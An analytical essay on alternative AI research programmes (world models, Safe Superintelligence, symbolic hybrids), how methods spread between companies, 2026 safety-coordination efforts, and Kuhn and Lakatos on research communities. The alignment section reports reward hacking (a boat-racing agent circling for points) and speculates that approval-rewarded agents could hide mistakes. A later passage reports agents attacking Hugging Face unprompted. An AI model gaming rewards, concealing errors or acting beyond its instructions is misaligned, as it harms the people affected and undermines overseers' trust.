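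‖P(E(x), z) − E′(y)‖

The predictor also takes an extra input z, which identifies the missing part or, for a robot, the action that came in between. To make the prediction easier, the lists can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed.

However, the simplest way to make prediction easy is to leave everything out. If both encoders always produced the same list, the distance would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. They often prevent it by making the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first, rather than letting the prediction error adjust it directly. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, instead adds a penalty that keeps the representations spread out in every direction. This makes training simpler and more stable, though it doesn't in itself make a robot more capable.

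The argument about leaves applies much less to text. A language model can list the possible next words and give each its own probability, so it doesn't have to predict an average of "stove" and "hob". Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's case is therefore stronger for robots and cars than for office work.

### What the robot could do

A robot can use such a model to plan. The robot encodes a photograph of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, and its current camera image. It then tries many sequences of movements in the predictor and selects the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It makes only the first movement, looks again and plans again. It needs no reward for the task because it uses the distance to the goal instead.

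Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. They used it to control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80% at picking up and moving unfamiliar objects.

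Sixty-two hours is little more than the supervised driving that Florida requires of a teenager, so watching video seems to reduce the need for practice. But moving a cup is much easier than driving, and a million hours of video is 114 years of continuous viewing. For the longer tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of intermediate steps, so people had done part of the planning. The model's weights stayed fixed while the robot worked, so the robot didn't get better at the job. The experiments did not include the second system LeCun envisages, which would act and learn from the consequences.

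LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and has no plans to generate revenue. It wants to extend this kind of planning from short physical tasks to goals such as launching a product in a new market, which the system would break into smaller and smaller steps. A robot that received one picture of a tidy kitchen and worked out the intermediate steps itself would be a clear advance. Office work would be harder because a picture can't show a successful product launch, so someone would have to find another way to represent the goal.

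Other companies use "world model" to mean something closer to a video generator. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that an agent can move through, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's startup, has written that systems of this kind, including its own, show what a viewer would see rather than "what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They will need much more data, and some startups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry. World models thus share the need for large amounts of data that critics object to in language models.

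Researchers also disagree about whether language models already contain world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network was never shown a board or the rules, but it learned to represent the board internally and used that representation to choose moves. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet the map implied by their internal representations contained many impossible routes. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a sound model of the world. LeCun's supporters can fairly cite this result, but it doesn't show that JEPA would have produced a better map.

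### What is known about Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is harder to assess because Sutskever, who argues that models generalise too poorly, keeps his remedy secret. The company's notices confirm little beyond its finances and leadership. Its *Updates* (2025) records a $1 billion funding round in September 2024 and the departure of co-founder Daniel Gross in June 2025, after which Sutskever became chief executive. On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) confirmed its investment and the planned tenfold increase in computing power, and quoted Sutskever as saying that Safe Superintelligence has "research that is worthy of scaling up".

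Nvidia did not say how much it invested in Safe Superintelligence. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion and lists an earlier round of $2 billion in April 2025, which valued the company at $32 billion. Including the first $1 billion, the total is $8 billion, as The Economist also reports. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says only that the company has raised more than $7 billion.

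The technical claims are rumours. In August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in Safe Superintelligence, said the company would launch its first model within days. Globes cited unnamed experts who said the model could update its weights while reading a document, which would be a form of test-time training. It also quoted a Toronto researcher who claimed to have used an anonymous company's model that could draw on everything he had written in 15 years. He did not say the company was Safe Superintelligence. Even if his account is accurate, it is weak evidence that the model's weights changed, because a frozen model with a good search tool could do much the same.

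FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from the company as of 14 November, and put the chance of one by the end of the year at 5%. No release had come to light by early December. FutureSearch's estimate had been 38% in August, when the rumour was fresh, which shows how little other evidence it had. Its forecasters think the company is probably at the start of a long period of training on its new computers. That fits Sutskever's remark about scaling up, but the remark also suggests that his undisclosed idea has so far been tested only at a smaller scale.

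If the rumour about test-time training is right, the company may be extending the current approach more than replacing it. A sceptic would also want to see the model learn an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, keep it for months and apply it to new cases, not just remember a document.

### Symbols and brains

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that any neural network alone can invent something completely new. He told Transformer that a language model is like a net that will always have small holes, however tightly one weaves it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic AI, the older method of manipulating explicit concepts and rules. The system can change its graph of concepts after training.

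The company's first demonstration doesn't establish much. Its system proposed a layered lattice, modelled on a butterfly's wing, for a 3D-printed sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when a Transformer writer and her editor gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The original mathematics that OpenAI reports also poses a problem for Cao's position, unless he counts a new proof as a rearrangement of old ideas.

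Puzzles provide better evidence for symbolic methods. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It tackles ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that requires working out a rule from a few examples. AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples, because a short program that reproduces all of them has probably captured the rule. It scored 13.33% on the public test, at a cost of $0.000035 a puzzle. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry in a contest with limited computing power, it scored 31.53%, which Case and Danger report is better than either achieved alone.

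Large commercial models score far higher on the benchmark but cost far more to run. AlexNot also relies on pattern-matchers that its designers built in. Sutton warned against this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. Case and Danger offer their program as proof that symbolic reasoning can make a hybrid system cheaper and easier to inspect, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

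Brain-inspired research starts from the observation that people learn from little data and use little power. It overlaps with the other programmes, since temporal-difference learning has a counterpart in the brain and LeCun's design borrows loosely from neuroscience. A method doesn't necessarily work better because it resembles the brain. Adam Marblestone, for example, has doubts about how well human learning would work outside the human world.

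### How different these routes are

The large companies already study most of these ideas. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for huge models that simulate the world. Meta hired Tim Brooks, who had been leading that work, and Microsoft is building models that generate video-game environments as people play. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, to investigate new architectures. The two best demonstrations described here, V-JEPA 2 and AlphaZero, came from Meta and DeepMind, and the startups hope to build on them.

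The alternative approaches differ in how far they depart from current methods. Silver goes furthest by rejecting human examples altogether. LeCun keeps deep learning and pretraining on huge datasets but changes what the network predicts. Cao keeps the language model and adds to it. The label a company uses is a poor guide to how new its approach is. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, joked in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

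But a large company may study an idea without giving it enough computing power or enough time to fail and try again. A startup that has raised a billion dollars for one idea can spend nearly all of it on that idea. If one of these methods worked, a large company could probably combine it with a language model, and the result might be hard to classify as a current method or an alternative. It would then be better to judge the system by how much of the pretrained language model it still needed than by who had built it.

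### Whether such learners would be harder to align

Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. A model trained on a large sample of human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can adjust. An agent that learns only from reward doesn't start with those values. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game that also awarded points for hitting targets. The agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent with a badly chosen reward could do far more damage if it were running a hospital.

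This is a serious objection to Silver's plan, though the current approach gives less protection than it might seem to. Human writing also contains deceit and cruelty, and companies now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, which can reward the same kind of shortcut. Silver and Sutton reply that an agent learning from experience could notice that people were unhappy and change its behaviour, and that its reward could change too. That would help with mistakes people notice, but an agent rewarded for their approval might also learn to hide its other mistakes.

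LeCun proposes a different safeguard, in which the system chooses its actions by explicit objectives, some of which act as fixed guardrails. People could inspect those objectives, which is hard to do with values spread across a language model's weights. But the guardrails would apply to the system's abstract representation of the world. If training had taught the encoder to discard a detail as unimportant, such as a cat asleep behind the robot's wheel, a rule against harming animals could not protect the cat.

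Safe Superintelligence says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but it has published no method that outsiders could examine. Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change the nature of such a model in unexpected ways. His warning applies to any of these programmes that produces a system which keeps learning after release.

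## How competing companies come to use the same methods

If one of these companies built a system that learned as people do, its rivals would try to build one too. The current approach spread that way. Google researchers published the transformer, OpenAI showed what a very large one could do, and within a few years every leading AI company was training similar models. Whether such a system would spread as quickly depends on how much rivals can find out about it and how much of that they can copy.

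### Sharing a method, a belief or a goal

Companies can use the same method and disagree about whether it will be enough. Google DeepMind and Anthropic train their models in much the same way, yet Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, while Dario Amodei is almost certain that the current approach will be enough. LeCun and Sutskever agree that it won't be enough but are trying different approaches. Companies can also share a goal, such as keeping AI under human control, but disagree about how to reach it.

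Sutskever told Patel that "in the end there will be a convergence of strategies". Patel took this to mean that everyone would adopt the same learning method and asked why. Sutskever replied that he had mainly meant strategies for alignment, or what companies should make a superintelligent system care about. He confidently predicted that as AI became more powerful, it would become clear to everyone that the first superintelligent systems should care about people, or about all sentient life. He thought companies would "probably" converge on a technical approach as well, but he said little about how.

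### How information reaches rivals

Companies learn what is possible from their rivals' products. Sutskever told Patel that if one company released a human-like learner, the others wouldn't know how it worked, but they would know that "something different is possible, and that is information". This matters because a failed experiment may mean either that the idea is wrong or that the code has a bug. Sutskever says researchers need a strong belief in an idea to keep going when the data contradict it.

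A rival's success can supply that belief. Suppose a team gives an approach a 20% chance of being workable, and that even a workable approach fails 70% of the time on any one attempt. After three failures, the chance that it is workable falls to

0.2 × 0.7³ / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8) ≈ 8%

and most managers would cancel the project. If a competitor's product had first raised the team's confidence to 90%, the same three failures would leave it at about 76%, and the team would probably look for the bug.

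Companies can learn a method from a paper, and sometimes also what didn't work. Open weights let anyone run, examine and further train a finished network, but they don't reveal the training data or earlier failed runs. The leading American companies now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 didn't disclose the model's size, dataset or training method, whereas DeepSeek still describes its designs in detail. OpenAI's perplexity figures show rivals how fast its pretraining has improved, but not how OpenAI achieved this.

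Researchers who change employers can't legally take the code or the weights, but they do take much of what papers leave out, such as how to rescue an unstable training run or which promising ideas didn't work. Sutskever said that Meta offered to buy Safe Superintelligence and that he refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross then became the only member of the company to leave for Meta. Companies also use similar methods partly because some of their founders had the same employer. Amodei and Sutskever both worked at OpenAI before founding their own companies, so Anthropic didn't have to discover large language models independently.

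A company can also train its model on a rival's answers. The answers show how the rival's model responds to the company's questions, but not its weights, its training method or any hidden reasoning. A company can also do this by accident, because chatbots now write much of the text on the web. When Patel remarked that different companies' language models are similar, Sutskever answered that their datasets might overlap more than people think. He attributed the similarity to pretraining, and said that models begin to differ in reinforcement learning, where each company devises its own training.

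Shared suppliers, investors and benchmarks push companies in the same direction without revealing much about each other's methods. SiliconANGLE reports that Safe Superintelligence will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia also sells to other AI developers. Globes lists Safe Superintelligence's investors as including Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Sequoia, which also backs David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence. An investor may learn enough to judge whether a project is promising but normally has to keep the details confidential. Benchmarks give all companies the same target, and each company can see from a rival's score what the rival's model can do, but not how the rival achieved it.

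### AlexNet, 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, the network, now called AlexNet, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best competing entry. Most competitors used hand-designed features to describe edges and textures, and trained only the final step that turned those features into a category.

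Within a year, most of the leading ImageNet entries in 2013 used deep networks. Other researchers could copy nearly everything because the Toronto group published its design and its code. Matthew Zeiler, who won in 2013, had studied what AlexNet's layers responded to and adjusted the design accordingly. Google also acquired the group's unwritten knowledge by buying the small company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had formed.

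Researchers had little to rediscover because AlexNet's main components were old. LeCun had trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. Sutskever told Patel that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could only run very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors (GPUs), but it won by a wide margin on a test that other researchers already respected.

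The belief that deep networks would work elsewhere spread more slowly. Speech researchers were already using them, but Google Translate didn't switch to neural networks until 2016.

### The transformer, GPT-3 and DeepMind

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later. According to Sutskever, no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel pointed out that the design didn't become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it more widely as they confirmed that it worked at larger scales. Sutskever agreed. The most important confirmation was GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, nearly three years after the original paper.

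DeepMind had been building a different kind of AI. Its best-known systems, such as AlphaZero, learned games by reinforcement learning. Transformer describes Google as "all-in" on reinforcement learning before 2017, but that fits DeepMind much better than the rest of Google, where researchers invented the transformer while working on translation. In December 2021, about 18 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, DeepMind announced Gopher, a larger language model. When ChatGPT became popular a year later, Google Brain and DeepMind "scrambled to pivot and catch up", according to Transformer. Google merged the two groups in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model that December.

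DeepMind could take the architecture from Google's paper and the general recipe from OpenAI's. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's weights or its full dataset, so DeepMind had to collect its own text and work out how to keep such a large training run stable. It was repeating OpenAI's engineering, but it already knew from GPT-3 that a very large language model was worth building.

Reinforcement learning remained useful after DeepMind changed direction. Companies later added it to language models and now rely on it heavily, so their products combine the two traditions.

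### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and published charts in which accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It kept the algorithm and the practice problems secret, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it released R1 with open weights and a paper describing the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

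DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that this kind of training worked and improved with scale. It already had a suitable algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, which it had published seven months before o1, but it still had to find out what to reward. Its researchers had little success with grading individual steps of reasoning or with using a search like AlphaZero's. Rewarding correct final answers worked much better. An experimental version called R1-Zero, which was given no worked solutions at this stage, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same contest.

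OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but accepted that the web pages it used might contain some of these answers. They could have improved DeepSeek's base model, but they probably don't explain R1-Zero's gains, because OpenAI never showed o1's full reasoning to anyone outside the company.

DeepSeek's tests suggest that copying is easier than rediscovery. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on examples that R1 generated, and the model scored 72.6% on the contest. When DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning to train a model of the same size, that model scored 47.0%.

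Outsiders don't know how closely the two companies' methods match. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI before it released o1, told Patel only that o1 and R1 "ostensibly" both learn from a grade at the end. The 130 days are the gap between the two releases. OpenAI must have worked on o1 for some time before September 2024, so DeepSeek was further behind in research than in products.

These lags of a year, 18 months and four months are weak evidence that copying has become faster, because the tasks were very different. DeepSeek made R1 by adding a stage of training to a base model it already had, while matching GPT-3 meant building a huge model from scratch. A continual learning method that worked on existing models, such as self-distillation, might spread about as fast as reasoning did. One that required a new kind of pretraining, such as the test-time training design by Tandon and colleagues,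 would probably take longer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models give some idea of how long a lead lasts. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best closed models (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). The estimate is DeepSeek's own, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

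A lag in months is the time an open model takes to reach the level of an earlier closed model. If the leaders speed up, the difference in ability grows even when the lag stays constant. At 1.9 times the old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, six months of progress equals more than eleven months at the old pace. The lag estimate also leaves out unreleased models, and Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the public when V4 appeared. DeepSeek may therefore have been further behind Anthropic's research than behind its products.

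The lag also doesn't show how DeepSeek caught up. A company could stay six months behind indefinitely by copying, without being able to make the next advance itself.

### Whether a continual learner would spread as fast

A rival would want both a continual learner's method of learning and what the system has learned since its release. A paper can describe the method, but it can't pass on two years of experience in thousands of accounting firms.

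Patel asked Sutskever why that experience wouldn't leave all the gains with whichever company got there first. Sutskever answered that in the past, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and competition pushed prices down. He then predicted that companies would specialise. One might become very good at a complicated area of business and another at litigation, each after using a lot of compute and building up a lot of experience. A third company could learn the same things but wouldn't want to start from the beginning.

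Patel objected that a system able to learn any job has no need to specialise. If one company had such a system first, it could assign a copy to every job in the economy. The companies would divide up the market only if they all started at about the same time. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

The disagreement depends on how customers are divided among companies and trades. Suppose a follower releases its learner four months after the leader, and both then have the same number of customers. Eight months after the leader's release, the leader has twice as much experience, but after 40 months it has only 11% more. A head start therefore fades if the leader doesn't attract more customers. If the leader has ten times as many customers, it will always have more than ten times as much experience in total. But if those customers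 are spread evenly over 20 trades and all of the follower's are in one of them, the follower catches up in that trade after eight months and eventually has nearly twice as much experience there as the leader.

Sutskever's reply works in the last case, but only if experience in the other 19 trades doesn't help much. A learner that generalised as well as he hopes would carry more from one trade to another, which would strengthen the leader's position and weaken the case for specialisation. But he also expects several such systems to appear at roughly the same time, in which case no company would have much of a head start.

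Where a system stores its experience also affects how easily customers can switch suppliers. If an agent keeps notes in ordinary text, a customer can give them to a rival's model and lose little by switching, but the customer would lose any experience stored in the weights. A rival could recover part of that experience by training on the agent's answers, if the supplier allowed it, but the rival would first have to know what to ask. A company that wanted to keep its customers would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer learning in the weights, even where notes worked equally well.

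### How copying can keep a weaker method in place

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Neural networks lost out for decades because ordinary processors ran them slowly. They began to win when researchers ran them on chips designed for video games.

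Success then increases a method's advantage, because chip companies design their next products for it and programmers write faster software for it. Suppose a new way of learning needs half as many calculations as the current one, but existing chips don't suit it and do those calculations at a fifth of the speed. Learning would take two and a half times as long, so a company that timed both methods would reject the better one. Safe Superintelligence will have this problem if Sutskever's principle differs greatly from current methods, because the company has chosen the same kind of hardware as everyone else.

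Companies can become locked into a method for reasons other than hardware. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone started doing the same thing and there are now more companies than ideas. He thinks the word "scaling" itself influenced people, because they took it as an instruction. Scaling was also less risky than open-ended research, because a company that spent more on pretraining could expect a better model, while one that told its researchers to discover something might get nothing.

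Companies copied a mistake when they built the early large language models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra compute for bigger networks, and developers largely did so for two years. The table shows how much text they used for training.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
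| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and did better on most tests with a quarter of the parameters. DeepMind found the mistake by checking a widely shared assumption about how to balance model size and training text, and other developers soon began to train on far more text. This mistake was easy to correct because testing it only required changing that balance, and the old chips and software still worked. An error in the learning principle itself would be harder to find, because varying the settings of the current approach would not reveal it.

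Sutskever thinks a small company can escape the lock-in because it doesn't need the largest computers to prove an idea. AlexNet and the transformer used very little compute, and he argues that o1's reasoning didn't need an especially large amount either. He says large companies spend much of their money serving customers and split the rest among many projects, so his company, Safe Superintelligence, can compete in research. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised. He also asked how the company would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without testing them at a larger scale. Sutskever's examples show that a small experiment can reveal a good idea, but they are weaker evidence that it can persuade other companies, which didn't take very large transformers seriously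 until GPT-3.

### Sutskever's prediction about safety, a year later

In November 2025, Sutskever predicted that fierce competitors would start working together on safety, and that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI felt powerful to the people building it. He also expected governments and the public to want to act. A year later, the first two predictions look fairly accurate.

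In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and competing companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter as one of the calls that led up to OpenAI's later proposals. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

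Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Alberto also lists Hassabis as a supporter in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Business Today reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also called for voluntary slowdowns that month.

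Amodei's reasons match the cause Sutskever had predicted, which was AI visibly becoming powerful. Amodei said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. There was also outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that politics forced OpenAI to act and mentions that California has sued the company over 80 alleged incidents, including the one at Hugging Face.

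The companies have put the shared promise into practice differently. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each the access it needed for a particular assessment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

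Evaluators could also carry technical secrets between competitors. Anthropic doesn't normally show METR the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. METR now works for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies therefore want to adopt similar safety practices without revealing their methods to each other, which is difficult when a model's architecture may affect how dangerous it is.

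In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way for safety practices to spread. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he names no company that changed its policy for this reason. He also concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

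OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, comes closest to what Sutskever hoped for. He had told Patel that it would help if someone could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he didn't know how. OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI also gives a competitive reason for applying the limits to every company. It paused work on its most capable models in September, at a cost, without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

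Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees with the call for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company has enough reason to be careful on its own, because customers won't use agents they can't trust and companies are liable for harm, The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* reports. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve security. But he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to products rather than to self-improving AI. He and Amodei share a goal and at least one method, but disagree about whether competition will make companies safe or reckless. The liability argument is weakest for the largest disasters,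 because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places Zuckerberg closer to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Huang sells chips to those companies, so he clearly has an interest in their not slowing down. Zuckerberg may have one too, since a common limit on the pace of progress could make it harder for Meta to catch up.

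President Trump rejected a slowdown more completely. He said the United States already had guardrails and that doubts about AI would benefit China, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Companies that want to coordinate may need the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions. The White House has since supported outside evaluation, which its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence recommends to the whole industry, but for now it does not accept a limit on how fast AI companies move.

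The companies have agreed much less on what a superintelligent system should care about, though Sutskever's prediction was mainly about this. He favours a system that cares for all sentient life, partly because he expects the AI to be sentient and thinks this would make such care easier to build in. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then eventually be AIs, so such a system might not leave people in control. Sutskever accepted that care for all sentient life might not be the best criterion. OpenAI says it wants people to keep control of the future, and a system that gave trillions of sentient AIs the same weight as people could well work against that aim.

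## When agreement among researchers is evidence

If three companies adopt a method after testing it separately, their agreement is good evidence that it works, but if two of them copied the first, the method was tested only once. Much of the current approach spread by copying, so the number of companies using it is weak evidence that it will reach human-level learning. Their researchers' opinions may be better evidence, depending on how the researchers formed them. Philosophers of science have studied such problems since the 1960s, often asking how a research community should divide itself between a leading idea and its rivals.

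### Paradigms and research programmes

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field rarely test its basic ideas. They share a paradigm, which includes model achievements that students learn to imitate. They work on puzzles they expect the paradigm to solve, which Kuhn called normal science. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues usually blame the scientist. If serious puzzles remain unsolved for long enough, scientists may start to see them as anomalies, lose confidence in the paradigm and look for another.

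The current approach fits this description fairly well. GPT-3 was an achievement that other companies imitated, and lowering a model's loss is a puzzle with a recognised kind of solution. Amodei treats learning on the job as one more puzzle, while Sutskever sees an anomaly in models' failure to learn the way people do. Kuhn's account doesn't settle who is right, because some stubborn puzzles do get solved. For about 60 years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics rather than the theory.

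Agreement within normal science therefore shows that a paradigm keeps producing problems people can solve, but it is weaker evidence that the paradigm can solve every problem. Kuhn also thought that supporters of rival paradigms partly talk past each other, because they disagree about which problems matter. The two sides of the AI dispute understand each other better than that. Nearly everyone in it uses deep learning, and Amodei and Patel could discuss the same test, which was whether a model can improve at video editing over six months.

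Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher, wanted a more definite standard than Kuhn had offered. In a 1970 essay, he proposed judging a research programme by its record over time. Supporters of any programme protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting other assumptions when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures afterwards. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did.

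The hard core of the scaling programme is roughly that ability keeps growing with compute and data if the training objective is general enough. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, which is a narrow success by Lakatos's standard. The 2022 correction to the scaling laws also counts as progressive, because it implied that a smaller model trained on more text would beat Gopher, and Chinchilla did.

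Predictions about reasoning are harder to score because researchers predicted different things. Sutskever predicted in 2023 that dedicated training would improve reasoning, and o1 confirmed this. Anyone who had expected pretraining alone to be enough, and later counted o1 as a success for scaling, was explaining away a failed prediction. Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026 seems to be failing. Pachocki forecast transformative capabilities at a lower loss but didn't name a particular ability, so almost any impressive result would fit his forecast.

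The critics have a mixed record too. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model became. Chatbots were soon answering such questions. But LeCun also expected that watching video would reduce the practice a robot needs, and V-JEPA 2 provided some evidence for this. Sutskever's forecast is hard to score because it fits both continued progress and an eventual stall.

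The scaling programme has the better record on loss and test scores. Neither side has yet correctly predicted anything specific and new about whether a model can learn a job as a person does. Lakatos didn't think scientists had to abandon a degenerating programme, because it might recover, but he wanted them to be honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, scientists can't use this standard to decide when to stop. His objection is fair for a researcher choosing what to work on, but an investor could still use the standard by asking for predictions in advance.

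### Why a community shouldn't put everyone on the best idea

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 who always follow the better-supported theory. At first, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of burning by 0.51 to 0.49. Then an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reverses the figures, and every chemist switches to his theory as soon as the news arrives. Each has behaved rationally, but with the odds so close, the community would have done better to keep people working on both theories.

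Kuhn had raised this problem in a 1977 essay. He argued that scientists must develop a new theory before anyone can judge it properly, and that if they all chose theories by one exact rule, nobody would do that work while the older theory was ahead. One of Kitcher's examples is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that the necessary forces were impossibly large.

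Suppose ten teams want to build an AI that learns on the job, and exactly one of two methods can work. There is a 70% chance that it is method A. Every team using the right method has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. If n teams work on A and m on B, the chance that someone succeeds is

0.7(1 − 0.5^n) + 0.3(1 − 0.5^m)

The last two columns of the table give each team's chance of winning a prize for the solution, assuming all the teams working on the successful method are equally likely to win it.

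| Teams on A and B | Chance that someone succeeds | Prize chance for each team on A | Prize chance for each team on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 69.9% | 7.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 84.9% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 92.2% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 95.7% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
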